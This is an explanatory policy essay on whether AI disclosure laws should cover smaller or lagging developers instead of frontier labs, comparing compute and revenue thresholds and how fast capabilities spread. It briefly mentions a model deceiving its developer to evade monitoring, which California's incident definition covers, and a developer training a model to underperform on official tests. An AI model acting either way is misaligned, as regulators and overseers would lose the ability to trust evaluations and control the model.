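# Should disclosure rules target laggard AI developers rather than frontier labs?

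## The claim and three meanings of "laggard"

A disclosure rule is a legal duty to publish or report information about an artificial intelligence (AI) model's risks, its testing, or incidents involving it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have such rules, and all place the heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models. These are mostly frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest current capability. Some critics think these duties target the wrong developers, because those who come later or have less money need more oversight: startups, companies that adapt someone else's model, and groups that build on models anyone can download.

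Which companies a rule covers is a practical matter for a legislator, because an agency has limited staff to read safety reports and follow up on incidents, and every covered company must spend staff time on compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law one year on, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

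Much of the disagreement comes from how developers make models and pass them on. Building a general-purpose model, which can write text, produce code and do many other tasks, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. That number is the model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

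Other developers can avoid most of that cost. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Another company can then fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The maker of the original model is the upstream developer, a company that modifies it or builds on it is a downstream developer, and the modified version is a derivative model. Open development often has no single company that develops a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens downstream, though safety proposals tend to assume one, as Slater (2026) observes in *Supporting Openness & Safety*.

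### From a veto to a legislative finding

The best-known source of the claim is Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. The bill went well beyond disclosure. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the bill's targets, and that a law about only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

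Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This is an argument for use-based rules, which depend on what an AI system does, regardless of its size or maker. Howard (2023) made the same argument a year earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, reasoning that a model cannot hurt anyone until someone uses it. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that use-based rules let developers build unsafe systems and provide no way to enforce the restrictions on users.

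The veto message is narrower than the claim people now draw from it. Newsom argued that size is a poor guide to danger, and in the same sentence he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He did not propose moving the duties onto smaller developers. His description of the bill was also a little unfair, because SB 1047 would have reached some downstream developers. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the bill covered derivative projects in which a third party had invested $10 million or more.

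Newsom did not name a small, dangerous model, but the Assembly committee's later analysis describes a specialised one. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A compute threshold would probably miss a system like that. So would a lower threshold in a law of the same type, because California's definition of a "foundation model" covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data. A model can therefore fall outside the law because it is small or because it is specialised.

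On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, credited the expert study he had commissioned after the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and did not repeat his objection about smaller models. But the legislature had written that objection into the statute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which includes a finding that in the future models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk", and that more legislation may be needed then. The law still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its fullest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

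Legislators left that gap knowingly. An earlier version of SB 53 covered foundation models below the compute threshold, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The committee also acknowledges that, as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. To address this, the statute requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions. Until the legislature changes them, a frontier developer may choose whether to report incidents involving its smaller models, and a company with only smaller models has no duties under the law.

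### Behind, short of resources, or lax

The word "laggard" conflates three properties. A developer may be behind in capability, meaning that its best model performs worse than the best current models. It may be short of resources such as money, staff and computing power. Or it may be lax, taking less care over safety than it could. Strictly, a laggard developer trails the frontier in capability or resources. The definition should not assume that laggards are also lax, because that is a question of fact.

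The findings of SB 53 touch on all three meanings without distinguishing them. The finding about future danger treats "smaller companies" and models "behind the frontier" as alternatives, while the finding that explains which developers the law leaves out combines them into "smaller companies behind the frontier". Another finding concerns poor reporting, regardless of company size. It states that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

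A company can have one of these properties without another. Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies, is behind but not poor. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models, a group that generally trails the best closed American ones.

Writer, which sells language models to businesses, has fewer resources than Google or Amazon, but it does not look lax. Writer and another small developer, AI21 Labs, submitted their own reports for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), while the Stanford team prepared the reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI itself. Submitting a report is evidence of openness but only indirect evidence of care, since Anthropic did not submit one and still earned the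 top grade in the best-known ranking of safety practices.

That ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on public documents and survey answers. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is an example of a lax developer that is neither small nor obviously behind. It received an F. The index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking breaches of the company's own risk thresholds to release decisions. xAI scored 0.65 out of 4 and Anthropic 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Yet Bommasani and colleagues had listed xAI's Grok-3 among the frontier models of March 2025.

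DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has only some of the properties, and which ones it has depends on the date and the measure used. It also received an F and has published no safety framework. Bommasani and colleagues included its R1 model in the same list of frontier models, but by September 2026 Hedlin placed a newer DeepSeek model in the open-weight group that lags. On resources, the California study cites DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build hugely influential and potentially risky models. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also count as small by common business measures such as headcount.

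Leading developers are not necessarily careful either. Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and the Future of Life Institute reports that all four have since diluted or dropped that promise.

These distinctions matter because a statute needs a trigger that someone can check. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Revenue is a proxy for resources, and a rule triggered by a feature of the company, such as its revenue, is called entity-based. Laxity has no comparable measure. Officials usually learn that a developer is lax from what it discloses or from an accident, so a law cannot easily single out lax developers beforehand. It has to cover a wider class in which legislators expect to find them. Defining that class as developers that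 are behind, or as small developers, makes sense only if those developers actually tend to take less care.

### New dangers and known ones

Both sides of the argument can start from the same simple model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

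Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips raise *f*ₕ over time, and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ. As a result, a given level of performance costs less to reach, which the paper calls the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard dataset fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

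Suppose that a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, appears once performance passes some level *p\**. If everyone has the same chips and algorithms, whoever spends most gets there first, and others follow as the price drops. The model simplifies by treating compute as the main source of capability. There is also a large exception to this order, because a leader that releases its AI system's parameters lets everyone else skip the investment.

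Defenders of frontier rules argue that nobody can prepare for a danger that nobody has seen, and that the biggest spenders will normally see it first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to the veto, calls these "anticipated" risks and treats the compute threshold as a first filter. Regulators would require developers to test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, then restrict only those that the tests show to be risky. Testing every new model instead would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such danger, at a cost many startups could not bear. When the reply appeared in 2024, models helped an attacker little more than a web search did. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues describe models that have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so the risk Transformer wanted regulators to watch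 for has arrived.

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) makes a more radical version of the argument, in which the chief danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it, rather than misuse. It argues that current open-weight models are not capable enough to start that process and that developers outside the frontier lack the computing power to run it. It discloses that danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models, and it calls for a halt to frontier development, a much stronger measure than disclosure rules.

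The opposing case focuses on developers who follow the leaders. Once a danger is known, the leaders have at least encountered it and had a chance to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A later developer that reaches the same capability might not add the same safeguards, and it may get there soon. The UK's AI Security Institute put the capability lag, the time a following group needs to match a frontier model, at four to seven months for the cyber skills of leading open-weight models. If the follower publishes its model's parameters, it cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it.

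The number of developers adds to the worry, even if laggards are as careful as frontier labs. If each of *n* developers independently has a chance *q* of causing a serious accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* were 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance would be about 5% with five developers and about 87% with two hundred.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since one is talking about where a danger first appears and the other about where it does most of its damage. Pilz and colleagues accept both points. They conclude that oversight of the largest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that society's defences depend on how long a harmful ability takes to spread from its discoverers to malicious or irresponsible people. Warnings from the frontier may be most of what a government needs if that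 interval is long, but they come only shortly before the problem if it is short.

### What would have to be true

Showing that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models is fairly easy; the California legislature has all but said so. Showing that disclosure rules should target laggards rather than frontier labs takes a good deal more. Five things have to hold together:

1. Capabilities spread quickly. If followers need many years to match a frontier model, governments have time to build defences, and the frontier remains the place to look.
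2. The developers who receive those capabilities take less care with them. If Writer is more typical of small companies than DeepSeek is, closer oversight of them will turn up little, though the risk from sheer numbers remains.
3. Present rules miss these developers. A rich company that trails by a few months may still train above the threshold and have the same duties as the leaders.
4. Disclosure would change what they do. SB 53 sets no standard of safety for a company's disclosures to meet, so a lax developer could in principle comply by describing weak practices accurately.
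5. The law can reach them. A state can fine a company with customers and an office in California. It has much less hold over a laboratory abroad that posts its parameters online, or over an anonymous person who downloads and alters them.

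## How compute and revenue thresholds decide who must disclose

The three American state laws use the same two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on compute, with thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and lets its regulator make exceptions. A developer that lags in capability will often fall below the American compute threshold, and one well above it can still avoid most of the duties if its revenue is too low.

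### California's two tiers

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. In the text AGORA reproduces, affiliates are those who control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it. A small lab inside a technology conglomerate therefore counts as large, while an independent startup with a rich minority investor probably does not. Because the test uses the previous year's revenues, a company that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large only in 2027.

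Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. A developer below the revenue threshold only has to include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report doesn't have to cover what the developer knows about the model's dangers.

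The same developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. The duty to report incidents will probably apply rarely, because most of the definition requires that harm has already happened. The one case that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

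Only large frontier developers have to explain how they manage danger. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do about the results, how they protect unreleased model parameters and when they bring in outside assessors. Their transparency reports must summarise each model's risk assessments and their results. Every three months or so, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, with the model contributing in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

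Penalties follow the same division. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty section, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would break the law by hiding an incident, but that section provides no fine for doing so. Employees who suffer retaliation can still sue, but otherwise compliance by frontier developers below the revenue threshold depends heavily on goodwill.

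Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million therefore moved from the full duties to the lighter ones.

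### New York, Illinois and the European Union

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined a frontier model partly by a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also counted some cheaper models distilled from frontier models, which would have covered a few developers behind the frontier. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither provision. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements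 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The provisions that remain unique to New York are mostly administrative. Developers of either tier must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and share the cost of running the scheme. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. As in California, the main penalties apply only to large developers.

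Illinois copied these tests in July 2026 and added yearly independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays both the audits and the framework duty until 2028. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has compared the four laws, auditors check whether a company wrote its framework, followed it and published its reports, but are not instructed to judge whether its models are safe.

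The EU Act has a much lower threshold. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is also in the higher tier.

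That higher tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their providers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and a company that declines to sign it must show that it complies by other means. Under the Code, a company sends its full safety framework and model reports to the European AI Office, and publishes summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. These duties apply regardless of a company's revenue.

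| Law | Trigger | Main disclosure duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | All: basic model report, incidents within 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, with incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file an ownership statement | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
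| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same, with incidents within 72 hours; large developers also need a yearly audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
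| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the regulator | The above, plus risk assessment and reports to the AI Office | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Same as above |

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports the Illinois penalties and states that only the Attorney General can seek them.

### Estimating a model's training compute

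A simple formula gives a usable estimate of training compute for most language models:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, on which the developer trains the model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

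Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP. This is 63 times the EU's lower threshold, a little under two-thirds of its higher threshold, and about a sixteenth of the American threshold. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to train the same model on about 238 trillion tokens.

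The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, so *N* should be the number used per token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full trillion by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25, just below the American threshold.

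The legal total can also be higher than the formula's result because the state laws add the computing power used for the developer's later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The laws also have special consequences for companies that modify someone else's model. They do not count the computing power people use to run a finished model, although running a model longer on a problem often improves its answers.

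### Four developers under the four laws

A leading American lab has the full set of duties everywhere. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies these laws govern. The inclusion of xAI shows that a compute threshold can cover a lax developer that also trains very large models.

Moonshot would have had no duties under the American state laws for Kimi K2. In the EU, the model is above the compute threshold for general-purpose models but below the one for systemic risk, so Moonshot would have had only the lighter duties, and fewer still if its licence qualified as open-source. A successor would need about 33 times as much compute as Kimi K2 to cross the American threshold. Moonshot's revenue would matter only then, as would the harder problem of enforcing a state law against a company in China.

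Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on a number its developer has not published. The French developer Mistral released Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, in 2024 but did not disclose how many tokens it was trained on. The model crosses the EU's higher threshold if it was trained on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model of that period. It would have needed ten times as many to cross the American threshold. It is therefore quite possible that the model carries systemic-risk duties in the EU but none in California.

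A lab can train a model above 10^26 FLOP with little revenue, because investors can pay for the computing power before the lab has anything to sell. In the EU, such a lab has the same duties as Google once it puts the model on the market. In California, it must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, report serious incidents, make honest statements and protect whistleblowers. If it keeps the model in-house, it doesn't have to publish the transparency report or submit summaries of internal risks, which only large developers must provide. A well-funded lab could therefore build one of the most capable models in the world and tell California almost nothing about it until a serious incident occurred.

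So the revenue test exempts a developer that could be among the most advanced. Legislators presumably wanted to protect startups, but whether a young lab can afford to write a safety framework depends more on how much money it has raised than on its revenue. A test based on research spending would be a better measure than revenue, and some proposals for entity-based rules use one.

The number of models above the compute thresholds is hard to establish because many leading developers do not publish their training compute. Outsiders estimate it, and they differ over how to treat variants of one model and how much compute to add for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, had identified more than 30 above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold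 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The number of companies is smaller, since a leading lab trains several models, and New York's list of filers should make the number of large developers easier to check from 2027.

### Why legislators chose compute

SB 53 gives fair criteria for a good trigger. When California's Department of Technology proposes new definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer plans its computing budget months ahead, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

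Compute also tracks capability, according to the Assembly committee, because progress has come mostly from using more resources in training. A high threshold spares small companies without requiring a definition of "small", because very few can pay for 10^26 operations.

The weak point of these thresholds is that outsiders can't easily verify who crosses them, as the difficulty of counting models suggests. A regulator could ask the developer or its cloud provider for records, but a journalist or a rival usually has to guess.

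Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as an "initial filter", much as Transformer did after the veto. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and would use later tests to decide what precautions a developer takes. On this view, catching some safe models does little harm because the later tests would show that they are safe.

Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds, as governments have used them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds assume people can predict what models can do at each scale, which nobody really can. Better data, distillation and more compute at the time of use can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training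 compute.

The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different errors. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, later testing can correct the mistake, but it cannot help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because no one is required to examine it. People worried about laggards are worried about this second error, and on that point Hooker's argument is stronger unless a law has some way to cover models below its threshold.

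METR notes that under the EU Act, the AI Office can decide that a model below the compute threshold is covered, or exempt a model above it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the final law provides only for yearly recommendations to the legislature. The state laws also do rather little at Heim and Koessler's second stage, because large developers choose their own tests and no official has to examine the model.

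Better algorithms let more models at any given level of danger fall below a fixed compute threshold, while growing training runs bring more developers above it. The Assembly committee cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as models in 2023. At that rate, compute grows tenfold every 18 months, and a developer that uses a tenth as much as the leader crosses any fixed threshold about 18 months after the leader does. A rich laggard therefore tends to face the disclosure duties eventually, but later than the leader, while a developer that relies on methods that need less compute may never reach the threshold.

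### Lowering the line

If the threshold misses laggards, the obvious remedy is to lower it. A modest cut would bring the American threshold down to the EU's 10^25 FLOP. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, this would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, which seems manageable for regulators. It would probably cover companies like Mistral, and the larger Chinese developers sooner than the current threshold will. It would not cover Kimi K2, let alone a startup that fine-tunes a small open-weight model.

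*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) comes closest to showing how low a disclosure threshold would have to be to cover the smallest models that people can misuse. Puri, a researcher at RAND, first collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing them. He averaged six tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, then tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given score. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model scored only 52%, so this was not a test of frontier abilities, and Puri concedes that developers may tune their models to do well on such benchmarks.

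He then estimated the computing power that four kinds of attack would need with models under 30 billion parameters. Each estimate took its scale from a real case:

- a 2015 email fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti over $46 million, modelled as about ten messages to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks;
- the "Brexit botnet", in which 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks;
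- DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images, modelled as about 100,000 pictures in a month;
- telephone fraud with a cloned voice that answers in real time.

Puri measured how much computing capacity small text, image and speech models used on a single NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran simulations that varied message length, model size and timescale. To be cautious, he widened the resulting range by a factor of ten at both ends. For every attack, much of that range was within the capacity of one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop. Ten V100s, which a buyer could find on eBay for thousands of dollars, would be enough for even the upper estimates.

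The study shows that the computing power is cheap, but not that the attacks would succeed. Puri says it is not yet fully proven that models of this size are good enough, though he cites experiments in which small models performed well at parts of the job. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Puri asked whether regulators could tighten compute limits, and compared the compute used in the attacks with that used in ordinary work. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, and training a system to recommend advertisements took 10^18 to 10^19. Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car took 10^16 to 10^17. A 1,000-person company's daily screening for fraudulent emails took 10^14 to 10^15, and a day of transcription at a 20-seat call centre took 10^13 to 10^14.

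His conclusion that every one of these jobs needs more compute than any of the attacks looks too strong. The smallest botnet in his simulations writes 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a model of 2 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 10^16 FLOP, at least a hundred times his call-centre figure. The comparison is sounder for the protein and advertising work. Even so, no compute limit could stop the attacks without also stopping a great deal of legitimate science and business.

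Most of these figures describe *running* a model, however, while the disclosure laws count the compute used to *train* one. Even the largest of them is ten thousand times smaller than the EU's lower threshold. Phi-2, one of the text models in Puri's measurements, has 2.7 billion parameters, and Microsoft trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in two weeks, using 96 chips. That took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a training threshold would have to be more than 4,000 times lower than the American one to cover it. Such a threshold would also cover OLMo 7B, which took around 10^23 FLOP to train and which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built so that researchers could study how language models work.

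Even that would achieve little under a law like SB 53. The Ubiquiti fraud cost less than a twentieth of the $1 billion in damage that makes an incident catastrophic, so Microsoft would have had no catastrophic risk to assess. The voice and image tools would mostly fall outside the definition of a foundation model, whatever the threshold. The attacker did the harm but developed nothing, so would have nothing to disclose. Puri's results are good evidence that small models can be dangerous when misused, but they do little to support extending frontier disclosure duties to their developers.

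### Triggers based on capability

If compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, a law could use capability directly. For instance, the disclosure rule could apply to any model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, regardless of who developed the model or what it cost. A laggard that caught up would then have the same disclosure duties as the lab it had been following.

Capability-based rules are hard to apply because somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Testing every new model would bring back the cost that Transformer warned of, so the regulator would have to choose which models to test. Puri, who favours capability-based rules as a complement to compute, adds that good tests are hard to build and go out of date quickly. A developer could also deliberately train its model to do badly on the official test and well afterwards.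 The regulator would need considerable technical skill, and developers would have much less certainty before training about whether the law would cover their model.

Existing laws consider capability at a later stage. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, though it lets the company set the threshold. The EU goes further by letting the AI Office consider benchmark results and number of users when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. This seems the most promising way to deal with a dangerous laggard under a compute-based law. The regulator would leave most small developers alone but could impose the full duties on the few whose models matched last year's frontier. Officials would need to notice such a model soon after release, especially if the developer publishes its parameters.

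American states have so far shown little interest in a different trigger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with three laws enacted and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, while the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A federal definition could change California's tests even if Congress left state laws in place, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with any in federal law, as far as the act's purposes allow.

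## How long frontier capabilities take to reach other developers

In 2026 the best open-weight models have usually matched the best closed models from three to seven months earlier. That leaves governments little time to act on a warning from frontier labs. But the published figures cover only a handful of rich developers, and startups and individuals mostly get their capabilities from those developers.

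### How a capability spreads

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that has repeated through three eras of language models. A frontier lab pulls ahead with an advance, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. Other labs then work out what it did and do the same with their own models. Published papers speed this up, but rivals can also reverse-engineer a method that its inventor keeps secret. Copying mostly helps rich followers, because a lab that knows how to train a frontier model still has to pay for the computing power.

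Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training a model, which is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Everyone who trains models benefits, but not equally. If the cost of a training run falls from $300 million to $30 million, a large technology company that entered late can afford it, but nearly all startups still can't.

Small developers gain more from the falling price of running a model that someone else has trained. The price of using the cheapest GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which favours open models, also reports that DeepSeek interrupted the trend in August 2026 by raising its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

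A follower can also reuse an old model and improve only the last stage of training. Developers first train a base model on a vast amount of text, then teach it particular skills through examples and practice, a stage called post-training. The Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and attributes every gain to post-training, according to the technology company noze's *GLM-5.3*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding security flaws. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another company with enough chips and skill could in principle have done the same.

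Distillation is within reach of many startups, since the follower needs only a stronger model's answers. But the new model learns only what those answers contain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much further behind in attacking software than its general ability would suggest. One plausible mechanism is that closed models usually refuse to write attacks, which leaves a follower few examples to copy. (How the law counts a distilled model is a separate problem.)

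An open-weight release is the only route that costs the recipient almost nothing, and it serves startups and individuals as well as rival labs. The recipient is then limited by hardware. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader on an index of general ability, and the best model for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the only measured lag for home users. As of August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. So a company that can rent servers may be a few months behind the leading labs, and a hobbyist perhaps a year.

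### Measuring the lag

Most researchers measure the lag in the same way. They take the score of the best open-weight model on some date, look up when a closed model first scored that well, and subtract:

*lag on date t* = *t* − *the first date on which a closed model matched the best open-weight model of date t*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. Earlier releases fall in the same range, with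 lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI averaged the daily lag from January to late May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the index limited to cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covered both general and cyber skills in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

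Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human would need. Lyptus Research applied the same idea to 291 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Measured by | Ability | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December 2026 |
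| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
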